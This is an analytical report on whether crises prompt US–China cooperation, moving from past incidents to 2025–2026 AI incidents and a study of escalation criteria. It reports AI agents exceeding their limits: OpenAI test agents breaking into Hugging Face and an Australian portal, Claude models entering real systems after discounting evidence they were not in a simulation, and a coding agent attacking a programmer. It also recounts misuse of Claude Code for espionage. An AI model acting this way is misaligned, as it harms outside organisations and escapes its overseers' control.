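On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and said it had used faulty maps. Many Chinese people, including officials, thought the attack was deliberate. China suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. The two governments had set up a hotline between their leaders the year before, but Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls on it went unanswered. The governments later agreed on compensation but made no new arrangement for handling a crisis.

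In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline again went unanswered. China released the crew after the American ambassador delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

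The two militaries had agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, partly modeled on the US–Soviet agreement, but those talks had not produced detailed rules for how their ships and aircraft should act when they met. The militaries opened a direct line of their own, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. They agreed on detailed rules only in 2014, after several more close encounters. If the 2001 collision helped bring those rules about, it took 13 years.

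The Defense Telephone Link has been no more reliable than the leaders' hotline. When Beijing cancelled military talks in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it left the link unused without formally closing it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military declined the American defence secretary's call. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for talking.

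| Event | Line that existed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Leaders' hotline | American calls went unanswered |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Leaders' hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| Pelosi visit, 2022 | Defense Telephone Link | China left it unused and cancelled related talks |
| Balloon, 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | China declined the call |

Karson and Koh note that users of the Defense Telephone Link have to arrange calls 48 hours in advance. But the main reason for the silence seems to be political. The United States regards a crisis line as a way to prevent accidents, while China tends to treat contact as something the other side must earn by behaving well. China may also think that a reliable line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near its coast. Leaders who do not yet know what happened may prefer to say nothing until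 they have agreed among themselves.

The record leaves out calls that went through but were never made public, so it may make the lines look less reliable than they are. It also covers only crises in which one government blamed the other, so neither line has been publicly tested in an emergency caused by a third party.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 came five months after the aircraft collision and had no connection with China. The two governments soon began regular talks on terrorism, and in 2002 the FBI opened an office in Beijing. Cooperation remained limited, and they disagreed over whom to call a terrorist because China wanted to include Uyghur separatists. Even so, relations were noticeably better by the end of 2001 than in April, when they had been hostile. The case suggests that an attack by a third party can bring Washington and Beijing closer, whereas an accident between them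 drives them apart.

Crises interrupted contacts between governments, but diplomacy in a calmer period usually revived them after a year or so. China resumed climate talks in November 2022 and agreed to resume military talks in November 2023, at the meeting near San Francisco where Biden and Xi also agreed to talk about AI.

### The 2015 cyber agreement

One US–China agreement did follow a series of harmful incidents. For years Chinese hackers had copied designs, prices and business plans from American companies. Washington accepted that governments spy on each other, but objected to a state stealing secrets to benefit its own firms. Beijing denied doing this and did not accept the distinction.

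Hacking incidents at first made cooperation between the US and China worse. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up the year before.

The pressure grew in 2015. In April, President Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from stolen secrets. In June, the government disclosed that hackers had taken personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. The theft turned out to affect about 22 million people, and officials suspected China. This was ordinary espionage, not commercial theft, but it made the public and Congress angrier. At the end of August, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese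 companies, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington.

Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington in early September to negotiate, and on 25 September Obama and Xi announced an agreement. It had four main parts:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with an investigation into cybercrime.
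- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, with a hotline for urgent problems.
- Both would help to develop rules for how states behave in cyberspace.

The agreement did not cover ordinary spying or attacks on military targets, and no inspectors would check compliance. Kimmel considers the word "intent" its weak spot, because neither government trusted the other to judge why a hacker had taken a document.

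Commercial hacking did decline. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and found that their successful break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's possible reasons included the American charges and the threat of sanctions, as well as Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and campaign against corruption, which made it harder for officers to hack for private profit. Hackers may also have become better at hiding. The agreement's effect cannot be separated from these other factors using FireEye's figures.

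The two governments set up the hotline in 2016, but there is little public evidence that anyone used it in a serious emergency. Trump's first administration renewed the commitments in October 2017, but by then suspected Chinese break-ins were rising again, and a trade war began the following year. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from dozens of companies, and accused Beijing of breaking its promise. China called the charges fabricated.

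The agreement lasted about two years at most. It still went further than most of the two governments' statements on AI, because it set a limit on conduct and came with regular meetings and a contact line. It also complicates the idea that incidents cause cooperation, since hacking had gone on for a decade without producing an agreement. The hacking gave the United States a grievance, but China's reason to settle it came in the summer of 2015, when Washington threatened to punish Chinese companies at a time when Xi wanted a successful visit. That reason weakened when relations soured and other disputes became more important than sanctions over hacking.

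### Five conditions

The disaster cases suggest five conditions under which a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement.

1. **An existing institution.** Some body already has the expertise and standing to bring the countries together, as the IAEA did in 1986.
2. **Clear attribution.** Governments know what caused the harm. They knew after Chernobyl, and they still disagree about COVID-19.
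3. **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries. Three Mile Island harmed only one.
4. **Political alignment.** The governments that matter expect to gain from an agreement. The United States and Russia did not after Fukushima.
5. **A ready solution.** Somebody has already worked out what to do, as in the accident guidelines of 1984 and 1985.

Chernobyl meets these conditions almost perfectly, partly because they are based mainly on it. The other successes meet only some of them. Nobody had proved the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The Cuban missile crisis did little physical harm in either country, though it threatened both. In all three cases, officials had prepared a solution earlier and governments wanted it.

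Political alignment is the least helpful of the five for prediction, because once an agreement exists, one can always conclude that the politics were favourable. An analyst would have to find signs beforehand that the politics were favourable or unfavourable, such as DuPont's work on substitutes for CFCs or the American and Russian objections to the Swiss amendment.

The US–China cases provide a fairer test, because nobody used them to draw up the list.

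| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Hotline | Disputed | To China | No | No | Talks suspended |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Hotline and maritime talks | Disputed | To both, unequally | No | Partly | No new rules until 2014 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | UN and police contacts | Yes | To the US and other countries | Yes | Partly | Regular talks, FBI office |
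| Commercial hacking, up to 2015 | Suspended working group | China denied it | To the US | Briefly | Yes | Agreement that lasted about two years |
| Pelosi visit, 2022 | Several dialogues | Yes | None | No | No | Talks suspended |
| Balloon, 2023 | Military phone line | Disputed | Little | No | No | Call declined |

The list fits these events reasonably well. Those that met few of the conditions led to silence or suspended talks, and the September 11 attacks, which met more, led to some cooperation. But the entries involve judgement, and another reader could fill in several of them differently.

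Two of the conditions need changing for rivals. A clear cause helps only if it does not implicate either government. When Pelosi flew to Taiwan, everybody knew the United States was responsible, and that caused the quarrel. Cross-border harm helps if both sides fear the same thing, as the superpowers feared nuclear war. When one country harms the other, the victim wants an apology or revenge. The 1986 Chernobyl accident did harm the Soviet Union's neighbours, but the Soviet people suffered most, and nobody suspected their government of blowing up the reactor on purpose.

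The 2015 cyber agreement is the clearest exception. The two governments had broken off their talks, China denied responsibility, and the harm fell mainly on one side. They reached an agreement anyway because one of them could threaten the other. Coercion is therefore a sixth possibility, absent from the disaster cases, though judging by the 2015 agreement its results may not last.

The conditions for a crisis to advance cooperation were only partly in place for AI when the governments announced their incident channel. No international agency for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical knowledge and diplomatic standing. The two countries could use the channel and the proposals for comparing test methods after an incident, but the hotlines of 1998 and 2008 show that an agreed line is of little use if one side chooses not to answer.

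### Which cases people remember

Most of these cases appear in debates about AI because they are famous, and many are famous because they produced results. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, also includes failed attempts. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow rejected the proposal two weeks later. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 broke down after almost three years, amid doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing.

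The largest failure of cooperation followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The next year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that scholars see the late 1940s as a rare moment when governments took radical proposals seriously. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. It tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits that keep it behind, even when the technology is frightening. China could make the same objection to limits on AI training.

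Agreements that followed no disaster are also easy to overlook. Few people outside navies have heard of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and locks on nuclear weapons attract less interest than the Cuban missile crisis. Anyone who starts from a list of disasters and looks at what followed will miss them. This makes disasters look more necessary for cooperation than they are. Disasters also look more effective than they are if the list omits those that led to nothing.

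There are also too few cases to show which conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there are only six disasters to compare. Four of the six involve nuclear technology, and three of those were accidents that governments dealt with through the same agency, so they are not independent. A different choice of cases could easily have produced a different list of conditions.

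Hatz also sets out objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology at all. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop much of it, and it is harder to detect. Swedish instruments picked up radiation from Chernobyl within two days, and it could be traced to its source. Hatz thinks such differences can be useful because they help identify which nuclear solutions would fail for AI. By that reasoning, the 1963 test ban is a poor model for limits on AI training, since Washington and Moscow could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from outside each other's territory. The 1986 duty to report an accident is easier to copy, but it works only if a government knows the accident has happened and is willing to report it.

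## How Washington and Beijing responded to AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 have led to more accusations than cooperation between Washington and Beijing. The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 is the event most plausibly linked to the revival of their AI talks, and it harmed nobody. Neither government appears to have publicly named an incident as its reason for agreeing to set up an incident channel.

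| Date | Event | What followed between the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses a hacking campaign and blames a Chinese state-sponsored group | Beijing rejects the charge; no AI talks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos to selected organisations | Washington puts AI on the agenda of the May summit |
| July 2026 | OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Talks and a plan for an incident channel two months later |
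| July to September 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose that their models entered real systems during tests | No separate exchange known |
| October and November 2026 | Hackers disable refrigerators in French supermarkets | Washington blames a Chinese model; the Shenzhen summit goes ahead |
| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce weaknesses in widely used cryptography | No contact known |

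### The hacking campaign blamed on China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

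The company published its findings on 13 November. The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about them. Lin replied that he was "not familiar with the specifics", called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*.

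In Washington, Congress reacted first. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, writing that the case showed what state hackers could do with American AI even when the provider had strong safeguards. Two senators, Hassan and Ernst, urged the National Cyber Director to keep working with Congress and other agencies on the threat. By 9 December the administration had not publicly responded to this campaign or to any other Chinese hacking of government agencies in the past year, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025).

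Trade probably explains much of this silence. Trump and Xi had agreed on their truce in Busan only two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security. The sanctions were meant to punish the ministry for Salt Typhoon, a separate and much larger hacking campaign against telephone companies, but officials feared they would wreck the truce. The following week, Trump announced he was lifting a block on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

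A decade earlier, American criminal charges over Chinese hacking had ended the two governments' cyber talks, and a threat of sanctions had then produced the 2015 agreement. In 2025 the administration neither brought charges nor threatened sanctions, and the incident led to neither a rupture nor an agreement. This counts against the view that a serious incident is enough to produce cooperation, although the few successful break-ins may have done too little damage to be a fair test.

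### Mythos and the executive order

Mythos alarmed American officials because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems to attack. Banks used one of these systems, Fedwire, to move more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Bessent and then Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

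According to Mueller, Bessent then steered the administration away from its hands-off approach to AI and helped shape the executive order that Trump issued in June. The order set up a voluntary review process for advanced models and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. The Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. In late June, the company was still negotiating how to bring Mythos and Fable, the version for ordinary customers, back online.

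For most of Trump's first year back in office, the White House showed little interest in an AI dialogue with China, according to Geopolitechs. American policy began to change in April 2026. On 24 April, a Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors at their upcoming summit. On 7 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry still had "no information" to give about such talks. A week later, during the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails.

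Mythos probably contributed. News reports before the summit attributed the White House's interest to alarm over the model. Karson and Koh, who study US–China communication at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that its release appears to have changed the administration's approach to AI risk and worried its Chinese counterparts too. Geopolitechs suggests that such worry would lead Washington to seek talks with Beijing because reviewing these models would slow their release, and Chinese companies would then catch up faster unless Beijing did the same. Criminals denied access to the American models could also turn to Chinese ones.

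But Bessent gave a different reason for the talks. In his interview during the summit, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be discussions if China were leading. He also spoke of Mythos and of similar advances expected from Google and OpenAI, but mainly as a problem for American banks. His explanation does not rule out the other, because an official preparing to negotiate has reason to stress his country's strength rather than its fears.

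Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Beijing privately feared Mythos, a closed American model it could not access. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The first of six AI risks Chen listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours.

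Washington worried that criminals or terrorists would get hold of Mythos or a similar model. Beijing shared that worry, but it also worried about the United States having such a model. A promise to keep these models from non-state actors would address only the shared worry.

### Break-ins by companies' own agents

The summer's break-ins were accidents. From 9 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out about 17,600 actions in the systems of Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing models. Dubach (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached internal login details, a database and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it sent to users.

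Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI then asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

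OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had got into other sites, including an Australian government data portal, according to a November AFP report in The Straits Times. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

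No Chinese official seems to have accused Washington of being behind any of these incidents. Beijing's most visible response was technical. The committee that writes China's AI safety framework added a very similar case to its September edition. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, reports that an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agent and end the Hugging Face intrusion, and sees this as evidence that the two countries need each other when AI fails. Neither government had to make a decision for this to happen, because the model was already available to anyone.

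Relations between the two governments worsened in the weeks after the break-in. According to Xiao, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor. The American distillation charges followed on 8 September.

Twelve days later, though, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. Some evidence suggests that he was responding to the summer's accidents. In May, he spoke publicly of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh. By the time the officials met in September, the main American proposal was a system for reporting incidents. Around then, Bessent also mentioned AI agents as one of the risks in an interview with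 Axios.

The evidence on the other side is stronger. American officials had been exploring an emergency channel before the May summit, at least two months before the break-in. The Straits Times, not the officials in New York, connected the proposal with Hugging Face. In the Axios interview, Bessent gave a different reason for China's change of mind: "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

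The speed of the agreement also suggests that the summit mattered more than the incident. Bessent made the American proposal public on 20 September. The next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 26 September both governments had put the channel on their lists of summit results. They may have settled the matter privately beforehand, but the published text was short and left nearly everything open, so they could also have agreed on it in a few days.

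### The French refrigerators

In October 2026, hackers remotely disabled refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets and at France's public blood bank. Shops had to throw away spoiled food. In early November, similar attacks hit supermarkets in at least nine other European countries, but it is unclear whether the same people were responsible. French officials blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard on 9 November. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the charge, according to the Vietnamese news report *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* ("US accuses Chinese AI model of being behind attacks") (Báo Mới, 2026).

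On 28 October, before anyone had mentioned Chinese AI, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the French attacks. The ministry warned that hackers could now do physical damage, and advised using stronger passwords and reducing the exposure of industrial controls to the internet.

On 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told an audience in Washington that the Iranians had used "a Chinese model" in the attacks, which he called "probably the worst of all worlds". He said such models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He did not name the model or offer any public evidence. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quoted a Chinese professor, Hu Qimu, who expected Washington to use the claim as another pretext for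 holding back China's AI industry.

After the summit, Bessent went further, telling CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). This was wrong, since the hackers whom Anthropic exposed in 2025 had used an American model, and American companies' agents had carried out the break-ins of the summer.

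If Bessent was right about the refrigerators, Washington and Beijing should have found it relatively easy to cooperate, because neither had attacked the other and both had a reason to stop outsiders from using AI against infrastructure. The Chinese ministry was already warning about the danger. But France had blamed a state friendly with China, and Bessent had blamed the open-weight models that Chinese companies depend on. He concluded that American labs had to stay ahead to provide a defence.

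The summit went ahead despite the accusation, and Trump said afterwards that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But neither government announced anything about safeguards on open-weight models. On 10 November, two days before he linked the refrigerators to China, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models. The attacks therefore cannot explain that plan unless American officials had already made that link privately.

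### The weaknesses in cryptography

The latest case came on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign ones, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer forms of encryption. It did so because AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in existing systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported.

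Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed and do not affect the newer US standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to publish. They are keeping their methods secret and have tightened security around their best models. Nobody is known to have been harmed.

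There is no public evidence that Washington or the companies told Beijing before the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic mention only the US government. Washington did brief Britain, whose cybersecurity agency has confirmed the findings. A private message to Beijing is possible but seems unlikely, given what American officials feared. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, describes worries among intelligence officials that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The NSA also had reason to keep the details from Beijing because it might want to use the weaknesses itself.

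Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies responded indirectly in their statement, saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Beijing does not appear to have commented officially. In Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*, Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared the findings to cracks in a wall that would not break soon. The article complains that many Chinese firms have no access to the leading foreign models. It argues that if a few of those models find most of the flaws, foreigners will decide when China can start repairing its systems. The remedy it describes is better Chinese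 models and tools, and it does not mention asking Washington for a warning.

Chinese banks and companies rely on the internet's cryptography too, so this is a shared weakness that an exchange between governments might cover. But a warning detailed enough to help China repair its systems might also help it attack American ones. The governments could have jointly announced the need to upgrade without sharing secrets. It is too early to rule this out, because Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami mid-month.

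### Did the incidents cause the agreements?

An incident probably influenced an agreement if officials cite it as a reason and the agreement goes beyond what they had already planned. By these tests, Mythos is the incident most likely to have had an influence.

| Event | Did officials cite it as a reason for a joint step? | Did the step go beyond existing plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign | No | There was no step |
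| Release of Mythos | Press reports did; Bessent stressed the American lead | Yes, the White House had shown little interest in AI talks |
| Break-ins by companies' agents | Not in public | Partly; an earlier idea became a formal plan |
| French refrigerators | No; Bessent cited them as a reason to stay ahead | No |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | No | There is no known step |

China has been even less specific than the United States. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's remarks on AI in Shenzhen concern safety risks in general. The published accounts mention no specific incident, though Chinese leaders may have had one in mind.

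Summits explain the timing of the agreements better than the incidents do. Every joint step on AI in 2026 came within about a week of a meeting between Trump and Xi. The two governments took no comparable step in the weeks after Anthropic exposed the espionage campaign or after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials need results for their presidents to announce, and a promise to set up a channel is easy to make.

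But the calendar does not explain why the presidents began to discuss AI safety, because their October 2025 summit produced no commitment on AI. The change between then and May 2026 fits the timing of both Mythos and the progress of Chinese models. Geopolitechs cites an estimate by Amodei that China was only six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a US government test that put one of DeepSeek's models about eight months behind the leading American ones. Officials who read such figures could have wanted talks with China even if Anthropic had never shown anyone Mythos.

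The trade truce helps explain why the talks survived so many accusations. Both governments wanted to keep it, and in September they extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI channel was one of several arrangements at that summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists new boards for trade and investment, and a promise of better military communication. Since the two governments were setting up bodies for other disputed subjects, they might have set one up for AI even if no AI incident had occurred.

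American confidence is a weaker explanation. Bessent said that talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the president's confidence made it easier to approve them. But the United States was also ahead in 2025, when the White House was not interested in talks. Geopolitechs gives nearly the opposite explanation, that Washington became more willing to talk as China caught up. Confidence may better explain why the two sides agreed on so little. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the September summit, and he accused China of wanting to stop American progress.

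A combination of these explanations is most likely. Because of Mythos, the Treasury came to believe that AI could threaten the financial system. The summits gave officials deadlines, and the truce kept disputes over hacking and distillation from ending the talks. The summer's accidents may have made an incident channel seem more useful than it had in May. Of these factors, only Mythos and the accidents were AI events, and Mythos was not an incident.

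### What the differences between the cases suggest

When someone blamed a state or its technology, the governments argued or kept quiet. Beijing rejected Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign within a day, and Chinese state media treated Bessent's remark about refrigerators as an attack on Chinese industry. Neither case brought the two governments closer. Similarly, the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001 did not bring them closer, although this time neither government suspended talks.

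The accidents were easier to handle because a company admitted responsibility. For five days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but did not know whose it was. Once OpenAI came forward, nobody had reason to suspect a government. But both companies were American, and the best-known foreign victim was Australia, a US ally. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under attack.

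Demonstrations of what a model can do have had mixed results. They have no victim or culprit, so officials can discuss the danger without first settling who was to blame. That may be why Mythos could help revive the talks. But a demonstration also reveals that one country has a powerful tool the other lacks. By late June, weeks after Bessent had discussed guardrails in Beijing, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Mythos. After the discoveries in cryptography, officials worried about Chinese theft. In both cases Washington tried to restrict what others could learn or use, although with Mythos it also sought talks.

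All of the cases concern hacking or computer security, and none involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. As of early December 2026, no mass-casualty CBRN attack made possible by AI was publicly known, and AFP's explainer before the Shenzhen summit still treated AI-assisted bioweapons as something that might happen. The governments' response to hacking is a poor guide to how they would respond to a biological attack by terrorists, which would kill people, could spread to both countries and might be much easier to blame on a third party.

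Even for hacking, there are too few cases to show how much an incident raises the chance of cooperation. There is no comparable period with the summits and the trade truce but without AI incidents. The incidents also came so close together that almost any agreement in the second half of 2026 would have followed one within a few weeks. The September plan came five months after Mythos and two months after Hugging Face, and nobody outside the two governments can separate the effects of those two incidents.

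A state-linked AI hacking campaign with real victims produced no cooperation, so incidents of that size are not enough. The two governments resumed talks after an event that harmed nobody, so at least the lower levels of cooperation do not require a disaster. It is unclear whether a working channel requires one, because the two governments have not yet shown that theirs works.

Officials' private records could settle some of the remaining doubts. If American drafts from before July already contained a notification system, the summer's break-ins had little to do with it, but if the system first appeared in August, the case that the break-ins influenced it would be much stronger. As far as is publicly known, no American or Chinese company's agents have accidentally damaged an organisation in the other country.

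## Which kinds of incident would help, and whether a hotline could handle them

Cooperation would probably benefit most from an attack by criminals or terrorists that harmed both countries, and suffer most from an accident with a military AI system. These judgements are based on scenarios and past cases, because real AI incidents so far have been few and fairly small. An incident channel would help most after an accident, when one government knows something that could calm the other. It would do little good if the company responsible had not yet told its own government.

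### A test of rules for raising the alarm

Two governments need a way to decide which AI incidents matter before they can warn each other about them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response. They started with 27 candidates from AI laws and the rules for epidemics, aviation, finance and nuclear accidents. An assessor works through the eight criteria in order.

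| Criterion | What the assessor decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Whether AI helped cause the incident; if not, discard it |
| 2. Scope | Whether the law exempts the field, as it often does for military systems; if so, discard it |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether a model helped with a CBRN weapon, someone took model weights, or the developer lost control |
| 4. Pattern | Whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones; if so, assess them together |
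| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and whether it was severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5) |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it requires several countries to coordinate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems share |

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents generally have to reach level 4 and spread across borders to be escalated.

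The researchers then applied the criteria to ten real or alleged incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Hacking campaign with Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaign; Russian attempt to plant propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | Exposed database of a platform for AI agents; coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
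| Discard | Alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's role was easy to identify, such as the hacking campaign, and less well for harm that builds up gradually. People used Grok to make about 6,700 sexual images an hour at the peak, but a single image would not reach level 4. The researchers escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm only by grouping many small cases. Even then, neither reached level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions, so both results depend heavily on judgement.

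The ricin plot was the only CBRN case, and it was discarded at the first step. That was reasonable, because Indian authorities had not confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. After a biological attack, though, investigators might need weeks to find out whether the attackers had used an AI model, and a warning would be most useful during those weeks.

Gomez and colleagues find similar gaps in existing law. California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require a company to report only after harm has occurred. But a developer may see its model helping someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The developer also has the least incentive to report. California's law also has a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion, which would miss many serious incidents.

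The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and classified them, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The team finished its work before the break-ins of summer 2026, which would presumably have gone straight to "escalate" because the developers had lost control of their agents.

The criteria leave out intent, which is the most important omission for two rivals. The researchers did this deliberately, because officials rarely know intent in the first hours and because the rules on epidemics apply whether or not an outbreak is natural. The omission makes the criteria quicker to use, but it also means they identify incidents that call for cooperation without predicting whether rivals will cooperate. Under the criteria, the Claude hacking campaign was a clear case for international coordination, but Beijing rejected the accusation within a day.

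### Six hypothetical incidents

The judgements in the next table are inferences from past crises and the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Nobody has tested them.

| Incident | Attribution | Shared harm | Speed | Probable effect (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by a non-state group | Slow, unless the group claims it | High if the disease is contagious | Days to weeks | Cooperation |
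| Criminal AI-enabled attack on infrastructure in both countries | Hard at first, easier if both share evidence | High | Hours | Cooperation |
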